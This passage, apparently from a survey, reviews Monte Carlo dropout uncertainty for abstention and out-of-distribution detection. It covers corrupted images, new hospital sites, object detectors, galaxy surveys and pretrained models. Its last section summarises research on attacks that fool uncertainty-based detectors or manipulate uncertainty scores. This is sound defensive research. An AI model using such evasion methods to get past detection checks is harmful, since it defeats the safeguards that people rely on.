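Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, applied temperature scaling to two networks that sort brain scans into three tumor types and healthy tissue. This reduced the calibration gap for a single pass without dropout from about 0.07 to between 0.016 and 0.020. The abstention rule instead used the predictive entropy of 20 dropout passes without temperature scaling. Deferring the 5 percent of scans with the highest entropy raised accuracy on the rest from about 96 to 98 percent. The deferred scans therefore included about half of the errors, which is a strong result for a rule meant to catch errors. This result applies to future scans with a similar mix of cases. Sharma had planned an OOD test but had no suitable images, so the study gives no miss rate for unfamiliar scans.

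Better-calibrated probabilities do not necessarily lead to better abstention. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) used a dropout network with 30 passes to mark blood vessels in retinal photographs. Temperature scaling left the calibration gap at 0.038 and did not improve the choice of pixels to defer. Replacing dropout uncertainty with the variance across six rotated or mirrored copies of the image helped more. It raised the AUROC for detecting wrong pixels from 0.722 to 0.881 and took a third of the time. Maganti tuned the fixed deferral threshold on validation images, which assumes that errors on later images have similar scores.

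Other researchers apply conformal methods to dropout outputs. In regression, the interval containing the middle 90 percent of dropout predictions may not contain the true value 90 percent of the time. *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026) therefore tries intervals containing different shares of the predictions and keeps the one with the desired coverage on calibration data. This can correct a spread that is generally too small, but not one that is zero where it should be large, as at (0, 1) in the two-input example, where every such interval has zero width.

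*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) includes the model's uncertainty in the score. It uses part of the calibration data to fit a Bayesian model, such as a dropout network, that estimates the size of the prediction errors at each input, and it uses the rest for the conformal step. Intervals can then widen where there was little data to fit the Bayesian model. The guarantee is still an average over exchangeable inputs, so the width at an unfamiliar input is only as reliable as the approximate posterior.

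In classification, conformal methods return a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *ToxLens* (2026) applies this to the toxicity of molecules, using temperature-scaled averages of 30 dropout passes, and flags a molecule as uncertain if the set contains both labels. It does not use the spread across passes to form the set. The paper does not claim an exact guarantee, because it used the same validation data to select the model, fit the temperature and set the threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that many inputs with low entropy over 50 dropout passes still received large sets, so a rule based on set size would abstain on different inputs from a rule based on entropy.

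A user who has examples of OOD inputs can use them to tune the threshold and the weights of several scores. Narasimhan and colleagues propose one method that needs only familiar data and another that also learns from a sample containing outliers. The second can estimate the density ratio directly, but only for outliers like those in the sample. Ray's combined detector, which was trained partly on house numbers and noise, similarly assumes that new outliers will resemble those it was trained on.

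The choice of calibration data can matter more than the method. Srivastava and Kassetty adjusted their prediction intervals to contain the true value for 90 percent of molecules. When they calibrated on molecules that shared core structures with the training set, the intervals covered only 84.1 percent of the molecules with new structures. Calibrating on other molecules with new structures raised this to 90.4 percent, with the same model and test molecules. The adjustment widened every interval by the same amount, so it could not change which molecules had the widest intervals and would be rejected first. Calibrating on new structures also required laboratory measurements of such molecules, which a user who wants to detect unfamiliar inputs may not have.

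## Changed conditions in use: corrupted data, new sites and large pretrained models

A threshold set on familiar inputs keeps its false-alarm rate only if later inputs come from the same source. The source often changes gradually: a camera lens gets dirty, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a clinic begins to treat a different population. The fourth premise of the abstention rule is that the calibration still holds after such changes.

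### Valid labels and rising error rates

A dirty lens or a new scanner usually causes covariate shift, in which one of the available labels is still correct. Abstaining is then worthwhile only if the change has made errors likely enough to outweigh the burden of a hand-over. The abstention score should therefore rise with the error rate and stay low when a blur does not make errors more likely.

A shift can affect a calibrated score in two ways. It can give more inputs a high score, or it can raise the error rate among inputs with the same score as before. Suppose a system answers inputs with a low score and abstains on the rest:

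| Condition | Inputs with a low score | Error rate at a low score | Error rate at a high score | Error rate over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 90% | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Blur that raises scores | 60% | 2% | 30% | 13.2% |
| Blur that raises errors at low scores | 90% | 11.3% | 30% | 13.2% |

Both kinds of blur do the same damage to the classifier. When the blur raises scores, the system abstains four times as often but its answers remain as reliable as before, and counting abstentions reveals the change. When the blur raises errors at low scores, the system gets more than five times as many of its answers wrong without abstaining more often, so detecting the change requires checking answers against the correct labels. Conformal calibration does not rule out either case, because its guarantee assumes exchangeable inputs.

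### Corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared uncertainty methods under gradual shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, an early large study. They trained networks on clean images and tested them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures with 16 kinds of corruption, such as Gaussian blur, at five strengths each. Dropout and the variational networks used 128 passes, and the ensemble had ten members. "Last-layer" methods put the randomness only in or just before the final layer.

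For each method, the table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, summarized by the median and upper quartile across the 80 corrupted conditions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
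| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational network | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer variational | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout stayed well calibrated under mild corruption but not under severe corruption. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that methods that account for epistemic uncertainty do much better than temperature scaling as the shift grows. The ensemble clearly supports this, but dropout's advantage over temperature scaling in the upper quartile on CIFAR-10 is only 0.006, and temperature scaling needs only a single pass.

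A classifier with a small gap between confidence and accuracy can still be inaccurate, because its confidence may be just as low as its accuracy. The Brier score penalizes both errors and miscalibration, and lower is better. Its median on ImageNet was 0.754 for dropout, slightly worse than the plain network's 0.733, while the ensemble scored 0.667. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not reproduce the ensemble's advantage, which suggests that the advantage comes from separate training rather than size.

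The last-layer methods were no better calibrated than the plain network on CIFAR-10, possibly because the last-layer variance depends on the size of the features h_i, which blur may shrink. If blur halves all the features in a two-class network without a bias term, it halves both the average logit and its standard deviation. With a logit of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability is 0.88 and its spread across passes is about 0.11. After the blur, the probability is 0.73 and the spread is about 0.10. The entropy of a single prediction rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits, which is a useful warning, but the disagreement between passes barely changes.

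The results also depended on the data. On handwritten digits, the variational network was the least accurate without distortion but the best when the digits were heavily rotated or shifted. It lost this lead on larger problems, and Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods on digits does not reflect their ranking elsewhere. This is a reason for caution about demonstrations with a few rotated digits, including Gal and Ghahramani's. On 37 million records of online advertisements, where the shift replaced categories with random ones, dropout had a median gap of 0.085, the ensemble 0.100 and the plain network 0.097. Temperature scaling raised the gap to 0.113.

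### Referring patients at a new site

Moving to a new hospital changes the cameras, the patients and the staff's habits together, unlike artificial corruptions, which are easy to grade by strength. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested abstention under such a change in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. Screening programs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, decide which patients need to see a specialist. The researchers trained networks on 35,126 American retinal photographs, then tested them on 42,670 more from the same source and on 2,929 noisier photographs from India, taken with different equipment. The system referred the images with the highest predictive entropy to an expert. MC dropout used five passes.

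| Method | US errors, no referral | US errors after referring half | India errors, no referral | India errors after referring half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 11.4% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 12.4% |
| MC dropout | 9.1% | 2.6% | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| Ensemble of three | 9.7% | 2.8% | 12.5% | 7.6% |
| Mean-field network | 14.3% | 5.5% | 15.9% | 7.9% |

The half of the American images that dropout referred contained about 86 percent of its errors. On Indian images, the referred half contained about 55 percent. Choosing at random would have caught 50 percent. From the American to the Indian images, dropout's overall error rate rose only from 9.1 to 13.2 percent, but its error rate on the images it kept rose from 2.6 to 11.9 percent. This is close to the dangerous case in the first table, where the score no longer indicates which answers are likely to be wrong but the classifier still seems to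 work. Dropout did no better than the plain network on the Indian images, while the ensemble caught 70 percent of its errors and the mean-field network 75 percent.

The usual test of a diagnostic system, AUROC without referral, would not have revealed the problem. AUROC here is the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher disease probability than a healthy one. Without referral, dropout's AUROC was higher on the Indian images (0.940) than on the American ones (0.914). Among the Indian images that dropout kept, AUROC fell to 0.874 after it referred half of them and to 0.653 after it referred 70 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 88 percent. Both final figures could come from a mix of 83 healthy eyes, all labelled correctly, and 17 diseased eyes, 12 of which the network confidently calls healthy. With this mix, a clinic that monitored only accuracy would not see that the network had missed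 most of the disease among the accepted cases.

Band and colleagues also tested a change in severity. They trained on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested on 3,524 with severe or proliferative disease. The right label for all of these is "refer", and many of the signs are stronger versions of those in the training images. After referring about half of the images, dropout reached 100 percent accuracy on the rest, whereas the plain network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to do the same. The mean-field network did worse than the plain one, although it had done well on the Indian images. A good result under one shift is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same disease and architecture.

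A clinic can check whether dropout's American calibration holds at its own site by having an expert grade 100 of the accepted local images. The expert should find about three errors if it holds, or about twelve if the error rate matches the one measured in India. This check takes far fewer labels than training a new classifier, but the clinic has to repeat it when conditions change again.

### Object detectors

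A detector has to find objects as well as name them, which gives it more ways to fail. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, compared three sources of randomness in detectors trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. Dropout removes single units, DropBlock removes neighboring patches of a feature map, and stochastic depth skips whole blocks of layers. Stochastic depth works in residual networks, where each block adds a correction F_l(x_l) to its input:

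x_{l+1} = x_l + (b_l / p_l) F_l(x_l)

Here b_l is 1 with probability p_l and 0 otherwise, and dividing by p_l keeps the block's average output unchanged. The Bayesian argument for the method follows Gal and Ghahramani's and has the same weak step. It uses the divergence between a discrete distribution and a Gaussian prior, which Müller and colleagues acknowledge is ill-posed and replace with weight decay.

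The shifted images come from COCO-O, which shows familiar kinds of object in bad weather, paintings, handmade models, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. The table gives the results for dropout on ordinary images and on tattoos, the hardest set for two of the three detectors. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds objects and places and labels their boxes, and a perfect score is 1.

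| Detector | mAP, ordinary | mAP, tattoos | Entropy, ordinary | Entropy, tattoos | Rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.064 | 0.796 | 1.569 | 97% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.156 | 0.0092 | 0.0112 | 22% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.137 | 0.0936 | 0.1247 | 33% |

All three detectors lost about 70 percent or more of their precision, but entropy nearly doubled only in Faster R-CNN. On the weather images, RT-DETRx lost 12 percent of its precision while its entropy rose by less than 1 percent. Stochastic depth gave nearly the same results as dropout, so changing the source of randomness did not help.

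Müller and colleagues interpret the small rises as a sign of overconfidence. For YOLOv8x, the way the score is calculated may be part of the cause. Faster R-CNN gives one distribution over all classes, while YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx give a separate yes-or-no probability for each of COCO's 80 classes, and the score averages the 80 entropies. A box with a probability of 0.5 for one class and almost zero for the rest scores 1/80, or 0.0125 bits. YOLOv8x already scored 0.0092 on ordinary images, so its score had little room to rise unless several classes became plausible together. RT-DETRx scored far above 0.0125 from the start, so this explanation does not apply to it.

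Abstention is harder when the detector misses an object. The uncertainty score belongs to a box, and the detector discards boxes below a confidence threshold before anyone measures their uncertainty. If it misses a car in snow, there is no box to flag. The study's main ranking measure has the same limitation, because it counts how many of the remaining boxes are right and leaves out objects without a box. In one snow scene, DropBlock missed some of the cars that dropout and stochastic depth both found. It also had fewer false detections, so a measure based only on boxes can give such a method a better score despite the missed cars.

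On ordinary images, stochastic depth ranked right and wrong boxes better than dropout in every detector when each method used its best configuration. But for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8x, those configurations also used different confidence thresholds, and the threshold affected the results more than the number of passes did. When Müller and colleagues averaged over all workable configurations, dropout ranked boxes better in Faster R-CNN, and stochastic depth ranked them better in the other two detectors. They did not include a detector without sampling, so their results do not show how much of the ranking comes from sampling.

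### Galaxy surveys

Telescope surveys combine gradual change with unknown classes, since fainter and more distant galaxies look blurred and some galaxies fit no standard shape. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) trained a classifier on nine shapes, such as round, ring and spiral, and used about 15,000 merging, irregular and other galaxies as OOD inputs. They compared an ordinary network with one trained with IsoMaxPlus, a loss that replaces the logits with distances. The network learns one prototype point per class in its feature space, and an image far from every prototype counts as unfamiliar. They also tested a third version, adding dropout with 50 passes to the distance-based network.

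With the distance-based loss, the network rejected nearly 90 percent more OOD galaxies than the ordinary network did, at a threshold that kept 95 percent of familiar ones. The loss also reduced the calibration gap from 0.0095 to 0.0026, but adding dropout raised it to 0.0033. Prakash and colleagues credit dropout with improving calibration, and the combined version does beat the ordinary network, but in their figures the whole improvement comes from the loss. They did not test dropout with the ordinary loss, which would be needed to measure dropout's own contribution.

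OOD galaxies tended to lie far from the prototypes, while misclassified familiar galaxies lay close to them and had high entropy. A rule based on distance alone would therefore accept many of the misclassified galaxies. This fits Franc and colleagues' advice to combine a score for errors with one for novelty.

These results may not carry over to a full survey. The galaxies come from a project in which volunteers vote on shapes, and for several classes the researchers kept only images with at least 93 percent agreement. Ambiguous galaxies, for which abstention would be most useful, are therefore scarce in the test. The researchers also set the image magnification separately for each class, from 0.06 for galaxies between round and elongated to 0.16 for barred ones, so a network could partly learn to recognize the magnification. This clue would be missing in a new survey, where the class is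 unknown until the classifier has run.

### Large pretrained models

Many developers now take a large model that someone else trained on broad data, freeze its weights, and train a small final layer, or head, for their own task. They then usually sample only the head's weights, because estimating the posterior over the other weights would require the original data and far more computation.

*Beyond Accuracy* tested this arrangement on more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets. It used two pretrained encoders, one trained on general images and one on retinal images, and trained heads for three eye diseases with a dropout rate of 10 percent. Averaging 50 passes changed the AUROC for diagnosis by at most 0.002. For the heads trained with the standard loss, averaging slightly widened the calibration gap for two diseases and narrowed it by 0.001 for the third.

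Dropout in the head changes the logits only slightly. If 100 features each contribute equally to a logit of 2 and the keep probability is 0.9, the rescaled logit has a standard deviation of only 0.07 across passes. The variation is larger when the features' contributions have opposite signs, but the average logit still equals the one without dropout. Dropout in the head also leaves the features themselves unchanged. Hofman and colleagues' subensemble had the same limitation, and its disagreement detected OOD images no better than guessing.

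Varying the image had much larger effects. With the general encoder, averaging over 20 randomly altered copies reduced the calibration gap for glaucoma from 0.171 to 0.059. It also cut the average error on accepted cases from 0.078 with softmax confidence to 0.042. Using the spread of five separately trained heads gave an error of 0.106, higher than a single pass. But the same image alterations reduced the retinal encoder's AUROC for macular degeneration from 0.883 to 0.810, so they are not a safe default. The benchmark mixes all sites in training and calibration, so it does not test performance at a new hospital.

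*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) used variational inference to fit a Gaussian distribution over the weights of a classification head. The head took its features from RETFound, a frozen retinal model. On 1,878 images from the DDR dataset, it missed 129 diseased eyes. Referring the 20 percent of images with the highest predictive entropy left 72 of these misses among the accepted cases, compared with 83 when referring by mutual information, the measure of disagreement, and about 103 expected from random referral. Mutual information was again the weaker signal when false alarms were included, catching 30 percent of all errors to entropy's 39 percent.

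Mardhani reports no referral result for an ordinary head on these images, so the benefit may not depend on sampling. The tested head had also been trained on other DDR images, so this was a test on familiar data. To test a real change of dataset, Mardhani took a different head, trained on the Indian images that Band and colleagues had used for testing, and applied it to DDR without retraining. This head samples no weights and computes its uncertainty with a formula based on the training features. Its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.58, and it missed 616 diseased eyes. Referring the 20 percent with the highest entropy left 519 misses, more than the 493 expected from random referral. The failure shows that a score can look excellent on one dataset and be useless on the next, but it provides little evidence about weight sampling.

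One can switch on dropout throughout a pretrained model, but Gal and Ghahramani's derivation applies only if the model was trained with dropout. Müller and colleagues added random layers to detectors with pretrained weights, and with little further training the detectors tolerated dropout rates of only about 1 percent. The two newer detectors needed 20 more passes through the training data. A model whose weights have never adapted to missing units gives worse answers when units are dropped, and the resulting spread need not reflect uncertainty about the task.

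Sampling only the adapter weights is a compromise between sampling the head and sampling every weight in the model. In a common design, a frozen weight matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + BA, where A has only a few rows and B only a few columns. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, A and B together have 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent of the 16.8 million in W₀. Sampling the adapter therefore takes little memory, but it represents only uncertainty about how to adapt the model and treats the weights in W₀ as correct.

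The adapter changes the output for features h by BAh. If A is fixed and only B varies, all samples agree whenever Ah = 0, which holds along 4,088 of the 4,096 independent directions in the feature space. An input can be unusual in any of these directions without causing disagreement in that layer. Adding independent noise of variance s² to each entry of A makes the samples differ in these directions too, but each component of Ah then has variance s²‖h‖², which depends on the size of h and not on whether its direction is familiar. Useful disagreement would have to come from variances and correlations shaped by the training data.

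The experiments on pretrained models in this section all use images, and each pass gives probabilities over fixed classes. With a language model, two passes can word the same answer differently, so counting different outputs would overstate the disagreement. Text generation also usually picks words at random, so answers can vary even if the weights never change. A test of weight sampling on unfamiliar questions would have to group answers by meaning and compare the result with ordinary word sampling that uses the same amount of compute.

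### The cost of repeated passes

Let m be the computation for one pass, d the part of it in the last layer, and k the number of passes or ensemble members. Ovadia and colleagues compare the methods on this basis:

| Method | Computation per input | Storage, in copies of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | m | 1 |
| MC dropout | km | 1 |
| Variational network | km | 2 |
| Deep ensemble | km | k |
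| Last-layer dropout | m + (k − 1)d | 1 |

If the last layer takes a thousandth of the computation, 50 passes of last-layer dropout take 1.05 times as much computation as one ordinary pass, while 50 passes of full dropout take 50 times as much. Low-power sampling chips could reduce the energy each pass uses, but in ordinary software the computation for full dropout grows in proportion to the number of passes, k. Prakash and colleagues point out that this growth matters for large surveys. At one millisecond per pass, a processor would need about 12 days to classify a billion galaxies once and 19 months to run 50 passes on each. Running the passes in parallel shortens the wait but takes the same amount of computation.

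The simplest way to reduce computation is to run fewer passes. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, the Brier score for dropout improved little beyond five passes, and an ensemble of five models achieved most of the gain of a larger one. These results are for the averaged probabilities, not for mutual information, which tends to be underestimated with few passes.

Putting the randomness late in the network also reduces computation, because all passes share the earlier layers' output. If the random layers account for the last tenth of the computation, 20 passes take 2.9m instead of 20m. For dropout in RT-DETRx, Müller and colleagues found that randomizing only the last adapted layer gave a smaller calibration gap (0.042 against 0.073) and a better ranking of boxes than randomizing only the first. In Faster R-CNN, earlier layers worked better. These comparisons used ordinary images. On shifted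 and OOD inputs, Ovadia and colleagues found that last-layer dropout gave less uncertain predictions than full dropout, so it can lose the abstention signal on the inputs where it is needed.

Sampling is unnecessary for a linear head with independent Gaussian weights, because one pass is enough to compute the uncertainty directly. With two classes, the logit is exactly Gaussian, with mean μ = Σ_i m_i h_i and variance v = Σ_i s_i² h_i², where h_i are the head's inputs and m_i and s_i² are the mean and variance of each weight. A standard approximation to the averaged probability is the sigmoid of μ/√(1 + πv/8). With μ = 2 and v = 4, it gives 0.78, compared with 0.88 when the variance is ignored. However, the variance has the same faults as the samples it replaces.

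A system could also save computation by running extra passes only for inputs that get low confidence on the first pass. If a tenth of the inputs each get 50 more passes, the average computation per input is 6m. But a plain network can assign high confidence to an unfamiliar input, as Hein and colleagues proved, and that input would not get the extra passes.

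## Inputs chosen by an adversary

The changes described so far were unintentional. An attacker looks for inputs that defeat the system, so even a rare weakness can become a common failure. An adversarial input is one that someone has selected or altered for this purpose. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define it more narrowly as an input that is close to a natural one but gets a different label, where "close" means the total change is small.

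### What an attacker wants and knows

An attacker may want the system to give a wrong answer without flagging it for review. Suppose someone alters the image of a cheque so that a bank's software reads a 1 as a 7. If the passes disagree, the cheque goes to a clerk, so the attacker has to change the label and also keep the spread across passes small.

An attacker may also try to make an OOD input look familiar. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes software that counts crowds from surveillance video and reports how uncertain each count is. If an attacker lowers the reported uncertainty for footage taken in bad light, police officers may trust a count that is far too low. When the input belongs to no known class, the attacker does not have to change the label, because every available label is already wrong. Sometimes the attacker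 does not have to alter the input either, because dropout has no variance in some unfamiliar directions and the attacker can look for inputs that lie in them.

An attacker can also make familiar inputs trigger abstention. Ledda and colleagues give the example of raising the uncertainty of tumor images so that doctors waste time on them. If a system normally sends 500 of its 10,000 daily inputs to reviewers, an attacker who triggers 1,000 more abstentions triples the reviewers' work. Raising the abstention threshold would reduce the load but let more errors and OOD inputs through. For OOD detectors, *HALO* (2025) and *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) also distinguish attacks that make OOD inputs look familiar from attacks that make familiar inputs look OOD.

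The false-alarm guarantee covers none of these cases, because inputs chosen to defeat a threshold are not exchangeable with the calibration inputs.

A detection rate means little without a statement of what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge. At the first, the attacker knows the classifier but not that a detector exists, so a detector that works only at this level depends on secrecy. At the second, the attacker also knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained, but not its exact weights. At the third, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the detector.

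### Early results with dropout

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) assumes that natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. An alteration that changes the model's label without changing what the image shows should then push the image out of this region. If predictions differ across weight samples for inputs away from the training data, that spread would reveal the alteration. Random weights might also help because an attacker who prepares an input against one set of weights does not know which set the system will draw next.

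Feinman and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, with a dropout rate of 0.5 and the variance across 50 passes as the score. On CIFAR-10, four attacks each raised the variance for 74 to 94 percent of the images. A fifth attack, which kept altering the images well after the predicted label had changed, raised it for only 4 percent. Under that attack, an abstention rule based on variance would have flagged most of the originals before their altered copies.

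They also built a detector that combined dropout variance with a measure of how densely training images surround an input in the network's feature space. Its AUROC in separating altered images from unaltered and randomly noisy ones was 0.926 on digits, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on house numbers. These figures are weaker evidence for dropout than they appear, because the density measure probably accounted for most of the detector's success against the fifth attack, and the detector was trained on examples of the same attacks used to test it.

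Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argued for scoring inputs by mutual information because it should stay low for natural but ambiguous images, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. They compared it with predictive entropy on photographs of cats and dogs, using 20 passes through a pretrained network with dropout before its final layer. Across three attacks at two strengths, mutual information had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.73. Predictive entropy had an AUROC between 0.05 and 0.48, worse than guessing, so an entropy threshold would tend to flag untouched images before altered ones.

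In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found several errors in the experiment's code, including incorrect cropping of the noisy comparison images and a softmax function applied twice. With the errors corrected, neither score detected altered images better than chance.

Smith and Gal wrote that dropout alone is not a very convincing defense. In their table, all six attacks changed the label more often with dropout on than with it off. One attack changed it for 90 percent of images with dropout and 76 percent without. They also point out that mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. For example, if an altered input gets an average probability of 0.99 for one of two classes, its mutual information is at most 0.08 bits. An attacker who makes the averaged prediction confident therefore also limits the measured disagreement.

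To find the source of the problem, they mapped dropout's mutual information over a two-dimensional summary of the digits. The map had "holes", regions far from any training digit where the network confidently labelled meaningless images. Combining several dropout networks trained from different random starts closed some of the holes. This agrees with Djupskås and colleagues' finding that most of the useful disagreement comes from separate training runs.

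### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner tested Feinman and colleagues' dropout score along with nine other detection methods. With a threshold that gave a false-alarm rate below 1 percent, the score detected 96 percent of digits altered by two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that took no account of the detector, it detected 75 percent of altered digits and 95 percent of altered CIFAR-10 images.

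They then assumed an attacker who knew everything about the network and the detector except the random masks it would draw. Their first attack failed because the detector still caught 60 percent of the altered inputs. Their second fooled the classifier and passed the detector 98 percent of the time. A defense may therefore survive an informed attack only because the attack was poorly designed.

The randomness gave little protection because an average over many passes varies little from run to run. Consistent decisions require this stability, but it also lets an attacker with a copy of the network estimate the score in advance. The attacker can also estimate how reliably an altered input gets the wrong label. If it does so under each of 100 newly drawn masks, the attacker can be 95 percent confident that it will do so under at least 97 percent of all masks.

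Dropout made the attack harder. The average change the attack needed to make to a digit, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, rose from 2.05 without a defense to 3.68, which was close to visible. For CIFAR-10, the necessary change grew fivefold but remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defenses that was "not completely broken" and considered randomization the most promising direction for further work.

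Keeping the weights secret helped only slightly. When the attacker could see only a similar network trained on different data, the real network still misclassified 90 percent of the altered digits. Increasing the average change by another 15 percent raised this to 98 percent.

### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Carlini and Wagner's attacker had to cause a specific wrong label. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) credits Galil and El-Yaniv with the first attack meant to disrupt the uncertainty measure itself. Ledda and colleagues explain why such an attack can be easier. As an altered image moves from the right label to a wrong one, the variance across passes first rises, and it falls only after the wrong label has become dominant. An attacker who does not care about the label can avoid this rise. In Ledda and colleagues' experiments, attacks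 aimed only at the uncertainty manipulated it more effectively than attacks that also had to cause an error.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, 2025) tested both directions on a small variational network trained on handwritten digits. The OOD inputs were images of the letters A to J, and the score was predictive entropy. Without an attack, the letters mostly had higher entropy than the digits. The attacker knew the whole model and could change each image by a total of 0.5, on the same kind of measure as Carlini and Wagner's, which is less than 0.02 per pixel if spread evenly over the 784 pixels.

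In the experiment by Arce and colleagues, raising the entropy of digits, which would send more of them to reviewers, was easy and made the network nearly useless for OOD detection. Lowering the entropy of letters, which would let them avoid review, was harder, but a change of 0.5 still almost removed the difference between letters and digits. When both groups were attacked and only the images with the lowest entropy were kept, accuracy fell sharply whatever share was kept.

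A simpler model was harder to attack. In a linear regression with two inputs, ten training examples and an exact posterior, the attacker tried to quadruple the variance at a point within the training data. A change of length 1 was not enough, even though the inputs had a standard deviation of only 1. The variance of such a model grows only as the input moves away from the data, so the attacker could not raise it much without making the input unusual. Under the off-data argument, a score should behave this way, but the digit network's score did not.

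Arce and colleagues also limited what the attacker knew, in a different task. They imagined a winery that reports slightly false measurements to raise a wine's predicted value from about 1.4 to 3. The model was a small Bayesian network sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler. An attacker who knew the training data but not the architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. When the attacker had a third of the data, the prediction typically ended 0.73 from the target. That distance was 0.43 with the seven most informative of the eleven measurements and 1.36 with the seven least informative. When the winery tried to shift the spread of the prediction as well as its average, only the attacker with the least informative measurements did much worse than one with full knowledge.

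### A theorem about averaged gradients

A theoretical result suggests that an exact posterior would do better than dropout. Many attacks rely on the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which small changes to the input increase the error fastest. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, prove that in a certain limit the average gradient over the posterior is zero at almost every natural input:

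E_w[∇_x L(x, w)] = 0

Here L(x, w) is the loss at input x with weights w. In the proof, a wide enough network with unlimited data reaches zero loss on all natural inputs, so the loss does not change between neighboring natural inputs. Any remaining gradient must point away from the natural inputs. Every network with such a gradient has a counterpart that gives the same answers on natural inputs but has the opposite gradient. Both networks fit the data equally well, so under a flat prior they have the same posterior probability and their gradients cancel.

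The cat-and-dog classifier illustrates the second step. At x = 1 and normal brightness, its logit for dog is 2. If the weight on brightness has mean 0 and variance 1, about a quarter of the weight samples classify the input as a cat at a brightness of 3. The averaged probability of dog falls from 0.88 to about 0.72, but no brightness can push it below one half. A single network with a brightness weight of −1 would give dog a probability of 0.27 at that brightness. Averaging keeps the label as dog here, and the user could also treat the disagreement between samples as a warning.

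The theorem assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently wide and fully trained network, smoothly distributed inputs, a flat prior and draws from the true posterior. A zero gradient means that tiny changes to an input have no first-order effect on the loss, but it does not limit the effect of larger changes. The result concerns the loss at natural inputs, so it does not apply to OOD inputs that an attacker makes look familiar, or to attacks on the uncertainty score. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to the limit. They expect some protection from approximations to the posterior that need less computation, but none from networks trained on random resamplings of the data, because those networks differ from one another in the wrong directions.

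*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses the link between wide networks and Gaussian processes to extend the proof. It shows that the average gradient can vanish even if every sampled network is vulnerable on its own.

Carbone and colleagues supported the theorem with experiments. Under a standard attack, a network sampled with HMC still classified 97 percent of digits correctly, and a variational network classified 93.8 percent correctly. But random changes of the same size reduced the HMC network's accuracy further, to 85 percent. Carbone and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of vanishing gradients. It could equally mean the attack was not working, because an effective attack should do at least as much damage as random noise.

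Feng and colleagues' review of the code supports the second reading. The attack applied the softmax function twice, and very large logits caused numerical errors that set many gradients to zero. With these problems fixed, accuracy under attack was 2.2 percent for the HMC network and 0.1 percent for the variational one. Feng and colleagues dispute the evidence that real networks come close enough to the theorem's limit to benefit, but not the theorem itself.

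### New tests of Bayesian detectors

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks, including ones that used dropout or HMC, and attacked them with full knowledge of the model. The attacks reduced accuracy on digits from over 99 percent to about 0.5 percent for both the dropout and HMC versions of the same small network. An ordinary network had 1.1 percent accuracy under attack.

The detection test mixed equal numbers of unaltered and altered images and used predictive entropy as the score for deciding which to reject. It measured selective prediction as the *probly* benchmark does, by averaging accuracy over all rejection rates. If the network gets every unaltered image right and every altered one wrong, a score that always rejects the altered images first gives an average accuracy of 87.5 percent, random rejection gives 50 percent, and a score that always rejects the unaltered images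 first gives 12.5 percent. A second test mixed familiar images with OOD images and altered only the OOD ones, to make them look familiar.

| Training data | Method | Altered familiar images | OOD images, unaltered | OOD images, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | HMC | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| Digits | MC dropout | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| Digits | Mean-field network | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
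| Clothing | HMC | 41.3% | 77.6% | 45.1% |
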